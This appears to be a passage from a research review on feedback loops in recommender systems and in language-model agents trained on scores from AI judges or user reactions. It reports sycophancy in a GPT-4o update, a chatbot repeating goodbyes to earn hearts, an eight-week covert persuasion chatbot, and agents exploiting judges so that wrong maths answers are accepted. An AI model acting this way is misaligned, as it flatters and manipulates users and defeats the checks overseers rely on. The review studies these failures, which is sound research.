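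For each item, the simulated user follows the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. Barlacchi and his co-authors tested rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly a user's consumption was spread across items, and treated a higher coefficient as lower diversity. The coefficient is 0 when the user has taken every item in their history equally often and approaches 1 when one item dominates.

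The paper concludes that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes. At any one adoption rate, the average coefficient rose month after month, for all eight recommenders and on both datasets. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had much lower coefficients than other users, which suggests that following recommendations made their listening more varied. On the Amazon data the effect was mild, and with some recommenders diversity dipped slightly at middling adoption rates. Because coefficients rose over time, the paper calls the apparent gain in individual diversity "illusory".

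Four months earlier, the same group had reached the opposite conclusion from the Amazon data. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that the loop increased individual diversity, mostly among medium and heavy buyers. Both papers use the same model of independent choice, and much of the disagreement is about which comparison shows the loop's effect.

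The earlier comparison, between adoption rates in the same month, isolates the recommender's influence far better than the trend over time, because the experimenters changed the adoption rate. Diversity also declined over time at an adoption rate of zero, where users ignore the recommender entirely, so the recommender can't have caused that decline.

The rule for independent choice could also cause the decline. A user who ignores the recommender picks from a set made up of 40% currently popular items, 40% items they have often chosen before and 20% unfamiliar ones. The more uneven the user's history already is, the more weight the rule gives to popularity. So users are in a feedback loop even when they choose without the recommender.

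The measure itself may also contribute to the apparent narrowing. A household that buys coffee and one new product every month has a Gini coefficient of 0 after the first month, because it has bought two products once each. After a year it has bought coffee 12 times and 12 other products once each, and the coefficient is 0.42. After two years it is 0.46. The household's habits have not changed, and it has tried 24 new products, but by this measure its purchases have become less diverse. Any simulation that computes the coefficient on a growing purchase history will show some of this effect.

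The later paper's caution about the apparent gain is justified, though. With one of the recommenders, SpectralCF, the number of listeners per Last.fm artist barely changed from start to end. Users were spreading their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, which isn't exploration in the usual sense. The comparison between adoption rates also depends on how realistic the simulated shopper who accepts no recommendations is.

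The case against the recommender is stronger for all users' consumption taken together. On the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for total purchases under SpectralCF rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. When adoption rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee increased by 36% and purchases of other items fell by up to 86%. With three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between users more than doubled between zero and full adoption. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most 15%, and it fell slightly with a simple method that recommends items similar to past choices. Concentration grew more slowly over time on both datasets, so these simulations show no sign of the limitless movement in the DeepMind model.

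### Podcasts, music and film

Researchers can seldom turn off recommendations for a random half of a real platform's users. In spring 2019, Spotify instead compared two ways of recommending podcasts to 852,937 subscribers who had never played one on the app. Some saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country. The others saw ten that a neural network chose based mainly on the music they listened to.

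*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports that the personalized shelf increased podcast streams by 29% over two weeks. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the variety of categories in each person's listening was 11.5% lower with the personalized shelf. Variety across listeners was 6% higher. Individuals seemed to have become more specialized and more different from each other.

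Holtz and colleagues warn that the individual figure needs careful interpretation because personalization also changed who listened. It drew in many people who would otherwise have played no podcasts. Someone who tries a single true-crime show has a variety score of zero, so such newcomers would lower the average even if nobody's habits had narrowed. The experiment also left out the feedback loop, since Spotify chose the recommendations beforehand, did not update them during the test, and hid the shelf from users once they had played or followed a podcast.

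Variety across users rose at Spotify and fell in the simulations, but these changes were measured against different baselines. Spotify compared personalized lists with popularity lists, which gave everyone in a demographic group the same ten shows, so almost any personalization would increase variety across listeners. Chaney and her co-authors compared recommenders with an ideal one, and the Amazon simulation compared recommenders with people shopping on their own.

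The choice of baseline matters just as much for film and television. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with simpler ones. Viewing would be much less diverse under popularity rankings or traditional matrix factorization. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and barely increase diversity. If these estimates are right, the present system reduces variety only slightly compared with random suggestions. But they come from a model of viewers' choices, which the researchers checked with an experiment that varied the prominence of some categories. The study did not test how long-term exposure to random recommendations would change viewers' tastes and habits.

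Other experiments have found differing effects on individual variety. Holtz and his co-authors describe one, by Claussen and colleagues, in which personalization reduced the variety of what each person consumed, even in parts of the website that weren't personalized. In another, by Lee and Hosanagar, a new recommender reduced variety across customers but left individual variety the same or slightly higher. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes the same pattern in a study of music buyers, where personalized recommendations led people to buy more songs and made their purchases more alike.

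In observational data from Spotify, also described by Holtz and his co-authors, people's listening is more diverse when they choose for themselves than when an algorithm chooses. Users who diversified their listening over time did so by relying less on the algorithm. Both findings fit the idea that recommendations narrow listening, but people may also turn to search and their own libraries because they already want something different.

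Even where recommendations account for most consumption, it is hard to say how much they change what people consume. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of Netflix viewing began with a recommendation, but it counts any title on the homepage as a recommendation. If a viewer opens the app to watch a particular series and finds it on the homepage, those hours count toward the 80%, although the recommender may only have saved the viewer a few seconds of searching.

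*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides direct evidence that a live recommender learns from behaviour it did not originate. It reports a large randomized experiment, on a platform with an algorithmic feed, that followed a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the change and shifted the mix of categories in their feeds, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign had ended. The researchers used the shifts between categories, among other evidence, to distinguish the recommender's adaptation from the campaign's novelty or persuasive power. A temporary campaign can therefore have a lasting effect through the data the recommender learns from, but the effect here was higher engagement, which need not mean narrower choice.

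### How much of it is the user's doing?

Researchers have tried harder on YouTube than on any other platform to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, did this with automated accounts that copied real people. They took the viewing histories of 125 users from a large US panel, of whom 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched a good deal of far-right material. They over-sampled the second group because such viewers are rare.

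For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations. Of these three, one always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. If recommendations were pulling people towards partisan videos, these three bots should have watched more partisan content than the real person did.

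The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the real viewers they were matched to. The gap was small for centrist viewers and larger for people who watched more far-right videos. Each extra far-right video among a person's first 60 was associated with a further gap of 0.002 to 0.003 on the partisanship scale, so 20 more would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08 across videos. Real viewers who had just watched three or four far-right videos in quick succession also went on to watch more partisan content than their matched bots did. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it.

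In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist viewer's videos. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar's recommendations were similar to those a centrist would see. The homepage took longer to change, especially after a long far-right history, and still recommended a few far-right videos after 90 videos.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube moves passive viewers towards extremes, at least on desktop computers since the company changed its algorithm in 2019, although the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days to make the experiment practical. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because a partisan viewer picks the partisan video from a list rather than choosing at random, and that click affects the next list. The sidebar adjusted quickly to centrist viewing, which shows that it closely follows what people watch, which a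 feedback loop requires. The videos the first bot copied were also confounded, since real people had chosen them while using YouTube with its recommendations on. The gap between the bots therefore can't measure what those people would have preferred if they had never seen a recommendation.

An experiment with human viewers suggests that the list of recommendations accounts for more of the narrowing. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four studies with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For some participants, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched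 and two opposed it. For the others, three agreed and one opposed it.

Compared with balanced lists, the slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos in what liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered it for conservatives by 12 points. If people had chosen at random, the share would have shifted by about 12 points in each case. Whichever list they saw, people also chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have at random.

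In this setting, changing one recommendation in four affected viewing at least as much as people's own political leanings did. The experiment may understate the effect of those leanings, because participants in a separate test could only partly tell a video's slant from its thumbnail. Participants also had to choose among videos on a single political topic. On the real site, a viewer can switch to cookery videos or search for a favourite commentator, and much of the selection that the YouTube bots detected probably happens that way.

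Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) come closer to observing the loop in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, a month-long study of 2,142 frequent YouTube users. They gave participants a browser extension. For two weeks, it secretly played balanced news videos in a background tab for one group, so that YouTube would infer that they watched news. YouTube recommended more news to this group, and they watched more of it, from a wider range of political viewpoints, even after the extension stopped playing videos. A banner reminding another group of the benefits of news had no detectable effect. The study also found that recommendations affected later viewing more than viewing affected later recommendations.

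This intervention widened people's viewing, but the same mechanism could narrow it. If false evidence of an interest in news can lead people to watch more news, a log that understates their interest in astronomy can presumably lead them to watch less astronomy. The two readings of the YouTube evidence are also easier to reconcile than they seem, because a recommender can show a partisan viewer milder videos than they would choose and still determine much of what everyone else watches by leaving videos out.

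None of these field studies compared a recommender trained once with one that keeps retraining on its own results, as Chaney and her co-authors did in simulation. The Spotify lists stayed fixed, the YouTube replica did not learn from its visitors, and the bots used only the live system. A platform could make the comparison by freezing the model for a random group of users and retraining as usual for the rest, though it would have to retrain on each group's data separately. Experiments solidly support the claim that recommendations influence choice, but so far the evidence that *repeated* retraining narrows choice comes mainly from simulations.

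### Narrower viewing and political opinion

A change in what someone watches need not change what they think, although people often cite narrower viewing as evidence of political polarization. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, distinguish three things that a full account of the loop has to measure: what a platform shows, what users engage with and what users think. They found some evidence for each link between these three, but the effects were usually small and depended on context. The studies also measured these things in such different ways that nobody could combine the results to show a complete loop.

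Liu and colleagues measured both viewing and opinion on the YouTube replica, and only viewing changed much. They scored participants' views on the policy in question from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. Most effects of the slanted lists on these scores were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third study, on the minimum wage, where scores shifted by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth study, participants did not choose their videos but were assigned sequences that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The type of sequence made no detectable difference to their opinions.

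Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of daily use. The month-long experiment with background news videos also found no effect on political attitudes, though it was testing whether more balanced viewing would improve them. Neither result rules out slow change or large effects on a small group of susceptible people. Liu and her co-authors had trouble recruiting enough participants for sessions of this length, even on large survey platforms. They warn that if the effects are smaller than their studies could detect, controlled experiments may never find them.

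## Which parts of a recommender correspond to the agent and the judge

The argument that recommenders offer a warning about judge-trained agents has four steps:

1. Recommenders learned from feedback that their own recommendations had shaped.
2. As a result, they narrowed what people chose or changed what people liked.
3. Agents trained on a judge's scores share the features that caused this.
4. So those agents are at risk of the same failures.

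Recommenders certainly learn from feedback they have shaped, but the claim that this has narrowed people's choices is weaker. The evidence on repeated retraining comes mostly from simulations, and there is even less evidence of lasting changes in taste. This supports only the claim that recommenders can fail in these ways, which is a good reason to look for similar failures in agents but not a basis for estimating how bad they would be.

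The claim about shared features is harder to assess because each account of recommenders attributes the problem to a different feature: missing data in the cookery example, the order of the list in the simulation by Chaney et al., and interests that grow with each click in the DeepMind model.

An agent also lacks data on answers it never writes, but it samples at random, so it tries some unlikely ones. The *Autorubric* demonstration had about 1,600 groups of eight answers. In a run of that size, a style the agent uses 1% of the time would turn up in about 120 groups, while a style it uses once in 10,000 answers would turn up in about one.

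List order and growing interest cause trouble because they make a person's response depend on what the system did earlier. A fixed judge, by contrast, gives a cheerful answer the same score throughout training, though an adaptive judge might not if developers retrain it on the agent's outputs. So the argument depends on the kind of judge and on which part of a recommender it corresponds to.

### Two ways to match the parts

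Jiang and colleagues distinguished the user's actual interests, $\mu$, from the recommender's internal model of the user, $\theta$. A judge could correspond to either.

Suppose first that the judge corresponds to the user, the agent to the recommender, the agent's answers to the items, and the scores to the clicks. The failure in the DeepMind model requires the user's interests to change in response to what the system shows, so here it can happen only if the judge changes in response to the agent's answers. For example, developers might retrain a judge every week on the agent's latest essays, using the judge's own scores as labels. If the judge scores confident openings slightly higher, the agent will write more of them. The next judge will then be trained on many highly rated essays with confident openings, and may score them higher still. Scores could stay high even as the essays and the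 judge's standards both moved far from where they began. Developers could prevent this by not retraining the judge, or detect it by keeping the original judge and checking how often it disagrees with the current one.

Now suppose the judge is like the recommender's *model* of the user. The users are the people the agent should serve, and the judge estimates what they would approve of, based on whatever text and ratings its developers had. Like the cookery-heavy log, that data covers some kinds of answer well and others hardly at all. The agent corresponds to the step that puts the highest-scoring items at the top. This arrangement can go wrong even if nobody's standards change, because training pushes the agent towards whatever the judge overrates. Freezing the judge would preserve its errors. To correct them, developers would need fresh evidence from people about the answers the agent now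 writes.

| | Judge as user | Judge as model of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of the agent | The whole recommender | The step that ranks and picks items |
| What goes wrong | The judge's standards and the agent's answers drift together | The agent exploits the judge's errors |
| With a fixed judge | Standards can't drift | Errors stay in place |
| Warning sign | The current judge disagrees with its original copy | Scores rise while human approval stalls or falls |
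| Effect of better prediction | An agent that predicts the judge better may speed up the drift | A judge that predicts people better reduces the problem |
| Remedy | Freeze the judge or limit its updates | Get new human judgements and update the judge |

For a fixed judge, the comparison with a model of the user is clearly the better one. An adaptive judge can drift and, at the same time, make mistakes that the agent finds. Freezing the judge prevents drift but leaves those mistakes in place, and continuing to update it risks drift. Developers can avoid this conflict by updating the judge with labels that come from neither the judge nor the agent, such as human ratings or, as with Kimi K2, the results of checkable tasks.

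### Where both comparisons break down

A judge is in some ways much easier to work with than a platform's users. Developers can copy it, return it to an earlier state and query it about any output, which they can't do with a person who has spent a year watching cookery videos. If the cookery recommender's user had been a language model, developers could easily have collected the missing data by querying it about an astronomy video. But querying a judge reveals only what score it would give. If it undervalues a kind of answer, querying it 1,000 times only measures the mistaken score more precisely.

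Other differences make the agent's situation worse. A recommender picks from a catalogue, so the worst it can do is promote the most overrated item that somebody has made. An agent composes its answers. With just two plausible words at each of 100 places, there are already about $10^{30}$ possible answers, and training moves the agent towards those that the judge scores highest. A flaw in the judge can therefore matter even if no existing text exploits it. (Video makers also tailor their work to a platform's ranking, but they make one video at a time.)

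The judge and the agent may also make the same mistakes. A person who dislikes a video usually knows it, even if the recommender predicted they would like it. But a judge and an agent may have learned from much of the same text, and in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 they are the same model. If their training text often repeats a false claim, the agent may make the claim and the judge may accept it and give the answer a high score. Training on that score will then make the claim more common in the agent's answers.

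Users can also get bored and close the app, which is one check on repetition. A fixed judge's preferences can't drift as a user's can. But if it scores each answer separately, it gives the thousandth copy of a joke the same score as the first, so that check is missing.

There may be no person in the loop. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated an extreme version of this with recommenders that contain language models. In the main experiments, the simulation counted every recommended item as chosen by the user, then retrained the system on the result. One system used GPT-4o to guess film viewers' occupations from what they had watched. It got 93% of them wrong, and often guessed "film critic", which is not an occupation in the data. After five rounds the error rate was still above 93%, unsurprisingly, since nobody in the loop could correct the guesses.

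In another of these systems, the distance between two groups of users in the system's internal representation of their tastes grew from 3.73 to 9.29. This growth is weak evidence on its own, because Park and colleagues defined the groups by where users ended up and traced them backward, which tends to make the groups look most separate at the end. But they did the same for a conventional recommender and found much less separation or none. The difference between the two systems is better evidence that signals from a language model can change how a feedback loop behaves.

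### Language models trained on users' reactions

Some language models learn from their users' reactions, which puts them somewhere between a recommender and a judge-trained agent. The best-known failure of this kind is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The updated model was sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them at the expense of accuracy or good sense. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

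The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings had probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that most preference datasets similarly capture people's short-term preferences and may miss their long-term interests.

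OpenAI's tests before launch looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test was poorly suited to exposing the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the training had rewarded. The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it began a full rollback on Monday.

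This failure looks more like the result of a bad proxy than a runaway feedback loop. It appeared after a single update, and OpenAI did not suggest in either of its accounts that users' tastes had changed, so it fits the comparison with a flawed model of the user. It is also weak evidence about how much the ratings mattered, because OpenAI did not report their effect separately from the other changes.

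Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, isolated the effect of one reaction. Drawing explicitly on recommender practice, they trained a reward model to predict which messages from Meta's AI chatbot would get a heart from the user. About one message in 1,000 gets one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. With a weight of 0.1, real users gave 9.7% more hearts than with a weight of zero, but the helpfulness score from a separate reward model fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

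The chatbot also said goodbye more often. The share of messages containing "bye" was 0.7% with no weight on hearts, 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher. People often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had given no sign of leaving. The reward model treated goodbyes as a cause of the user's pleasure, when they marked the end of a conversation the user had enjoyed. Similarly, a recommender can treat the clicks an item gets for being at the top of the list as evidence of the user's taste.

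Before this training, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. But Han and colleagues had not trained any of those versions directly to get hearts, so they couldn't tell from the correlation what would happen when they did. The reward model correctly predicted that the messages it scored highly would get more hearts, but hearts are a poor measure of helpfulness.

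A reward model can also be wrong about the reaction itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, each version learned partly from real users' conversations with earlier ones, so this is a feedback loop over many rounds. The aim was to increase engagement, and the main reward came from models trained on comparisons by paid annotators. On user conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in a live test, a measure of how much active users engaged with the chatbot fell by 2.9%.

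The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply 61% of the time on live chats from its newest batch of data. On the three later batches, it did so only 50% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. The last reward model, trained on all the batches, scored 67% on the newest one. Nie and colleagues suggest that the conversations had shifted or that live chat is harder to predict. Either way, a frozen reward model can become unreliable when the product around it keeps changing.

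After version 12, the developers kept the reward model's preference for each new version below 65%, and engagement began to rise again. Nie and colleagues conclude that such a process corrects itself if developers monitor it closely. That seems fair for engagement, but the correction came from live tests with users, which an agent trained only on a judge's scores doesn't have. Because the tests measured engagement, they also couldn't show whether it was good for anyone.

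Users' preference for agreement may explain only part of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward learned from people's comparisons could pick up the rule that agreement is good, which optimization then amplifies. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreement in three datasets of human comparisons. The two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people more often preferred the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

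Bhattacharjee and colleagues then used a language-model judge instead of human feedback. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and had a language model write a rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They used GRPO to train small language models, some with these rubrics and others with rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the original rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. The effect is modest and comes from hand-picked values, and 20 random values produced gaps in both directions. Still, it suggests that a judge's instructions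 can make a model more sycophantic even when no user rewards it for flattery.

### A loop through people's beliefs

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn beliefs from people and repeat them back to users, and that later models then learn from the users who were influenced. They fear this will end in lock-in, where a belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge, even if it is false.

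In their model, one AI adviser and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every user takes a new, noisy measurement. The AI combines the users' beliefs, and each user combines the AI's belief with their own measurements. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. The users' mistake is to treat what the AI tells them as independent evidence, although some of it is what they told the AI earlier. Each round trip multiplies this recycled evidence by

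$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If the result is 1 or less, everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh the new evidence and the group grows more and more confident in a wrong number. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 give a result of exactly 1, while weights of 0.2 quadruple the recycled evidence on every round trip.

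Lock-in may be harder to reach than this suggests, because much depends on how the AI combines users' input. If it gave all the users together the weight of one person, lock-in would require $\lambda_2$ to exceed 1, so users would have to trust the AI's belief more than their own. Users could also escape lock-in by always giving a fixed share of the weight to their own measurements.

Qiu and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people and a trusted authority discussing four contested topics from a Reddit debating forum. On every topic, the simulated people converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority, and real people may trust it less.

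The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of messages from about 167,000 users of a site that offered access to ChatGPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend also turned downward on all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts if new versions have learned from recent users. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, variety fell after the switches on all six measures, but only two declines were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. New versions differ from old ones in many ways besides having more recent human data, and the topics people raise with a chatbot may not reflect what they believe.

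Qiu and colleagues consider recommender echo chambers the closest analogy, but with the substantial difference that recommenders adapt to each user, whereas language models mostly learn from all users together. Lock-in would therefore make everyone's beliefs more alike, as people's choices became in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalizing the models would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

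For any of this to happen, chatbots have to change people's beliefs in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to change beliefs deliberately, recruiting 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, though the change in support was statistically indistinguishable from zero. One openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and its support by 21 points.

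One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people whose usual conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

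These results are evidence against the idea that chatbots quickly reshape their users' beliefs, at least on one topic over two months. They are weaker evidence about slow lock-in, because Velez and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions but did not train it to persuade, and it never learned from the people it had influenced. It also argued against what people believed, whereas a sycophantic chatbot agrees with them, and it may be easier to strengthen a belief than to reverse it. Human users' resistance is also little reassurance when the feedback comes from an adaptive judge, because the judge's developers can change its standards as much as they like in a single round of retraining.

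## What agents learn from a judge that stays fixed

When an agent and an adaptive judge change together, it is hard to tell which of them caused a failure. With a fixed judge, any error the agent exploits was there from the start. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues name three causes: a single score loses much of what people care about, optimization pushes hard on that score, and the judge and agent adapt to each other. Only the first two can operate when the judge is fixed, because the feedback loop then changes only the agent.

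As in the *Autorubric* run, a rising score may come from better answers or from answers that the judge overrates. In either case, the agent may also be giving fewer kinds of answers than before.

### Wrong answers that the judge accepts

Mathematics problems are useful here because experimenters know the correct answers and can hide them from the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model solved 33% of 200 held-out test problems and the larger solved 61%.

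The judges were eight other models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Without seeing a reference answer, each judged whether the agent's final answer was right. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No". Wang tried 12 pairings of agent and judge, with two to four GRPO training runs of 150 to 250 steps for each.

After training, the judge accepted more of the agent's answers to the test problems in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance. Averaged across runs, accuracy on the same problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. The table gives the results for the smaller agent, which started at 33% accuracy. The second column shows how often the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one before training began. Guessing would give 50%.

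| Judge | Ranks correct above wrong | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 2% |
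| No judge (reward for correct answers) | – | – | 32% |

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. At least 66 of every 100 answers were therefore both wrong and accepted.

Most of the wrong answers that judges accepted contained no trick. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger agent correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted this answer. Wang examined 220 accepted answers that the automatic marking had counted as wrong. The first error was a faulty plan in 127 of them and an arithmetic slip in 54. In nearly all the pairings, the wrong answers that judges accepted were shorter than the ones they rejected, so the agents weren't getting wrong answers accepted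 by padding them.

Before this training, the agents had already written fluent wrong solutions, and the judges had accepted some of them. Training made such solutions more common, which shows that an agent can exploit a judge without inventing anything new.

To test whether the judges caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger agent's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points on 500 test problems, so its flat results were specific to the judges' rewards. The smaller agent gained 2.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so its failure to improve under the judges may have had more to do with its size or the short training. The falls in its accuracy are harder to explain this way, because it ended at 32% with the correct-answer reward and at 2% to 11% with the three weakest judges. This control had only two runs per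 agent.

### How much depends on the judge?

To measure the depth of judge hacking, Wang tracked the judge's false-positive rate, $\text{FPR}$, and compared it with its value before training, $\text{FPR}_0$:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}.$$

An $h$ of 0 means the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before, and an $h$ of 1 means it accepts all of them. With the smaller agent and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from about 0.27 to 0.86, so $h$ was about 0.8.

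Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start ended with lower values of $h$ (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each of the three model families where Wang compared sizes, the larger judge also did better. But size was a poor guide across families. With the smaller agent, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with $h$ values of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

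It is less clear what determines the speed of hacking. One theory is that it depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the agent's. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test this, and both went against it. In one, the pairing in which the judge had the larger lead reached $h = 0.5$ about 3.5 times sooner. But better judges also tend to have larger leads, and 12 pairings that share the same few agents and judges are too few to separate the effect of a judge's ability from that of its lead statistically, for either speed or depth.

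The experiment also provides little evidence about a weak judge supervising a stronger agent, a likely arrangement as agents improve. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and it solved about as many of the problems as the agent did. All the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first. Developers also can't tell from a judge's overall quality which of its flaws an agent will exploit.

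Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that arrangement at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In their baseline, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned competition-style mathematics from the verdicts of a smaller fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems, and the agent started slightly below that. The agent's accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. An agent rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%.

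So the agent benefited from a judge that it had overtaken. This may differ from Wang's result because the Gemini agent had more untapped ability. Wang's agents improved little even when rewarded for correct answers, whereas the Gemini agent could improve a good deal, and a judge with a rough preference for correct solutions brought out much of that ability. In practice, though, developers would struggle to keep the gain. Kenton and colleagues could see when performance peaked because they had the correct answers, but developers who rely on a judge because they lack those answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

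### When a stronger judge is wrong too

For essays and stories, researchers often check an agent's work with a stronger language model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, measures hacking partly by the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family, but adds that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". The GRPO experiments by Liu and colleagues, introduced earlier, show why this caution matters.

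Liu and colleagues treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, trained agents on the smaller judges' scores, and then had the large model grade the agents on new requests. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned before scoring.

With judges that scored immediately, most agents eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, but their scores from the gold judge followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. Larger judges delayed the fall without preventing it. Agents trained with reasoning judges succeeded by the experiment's own measure, because their scores from the gold judge also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

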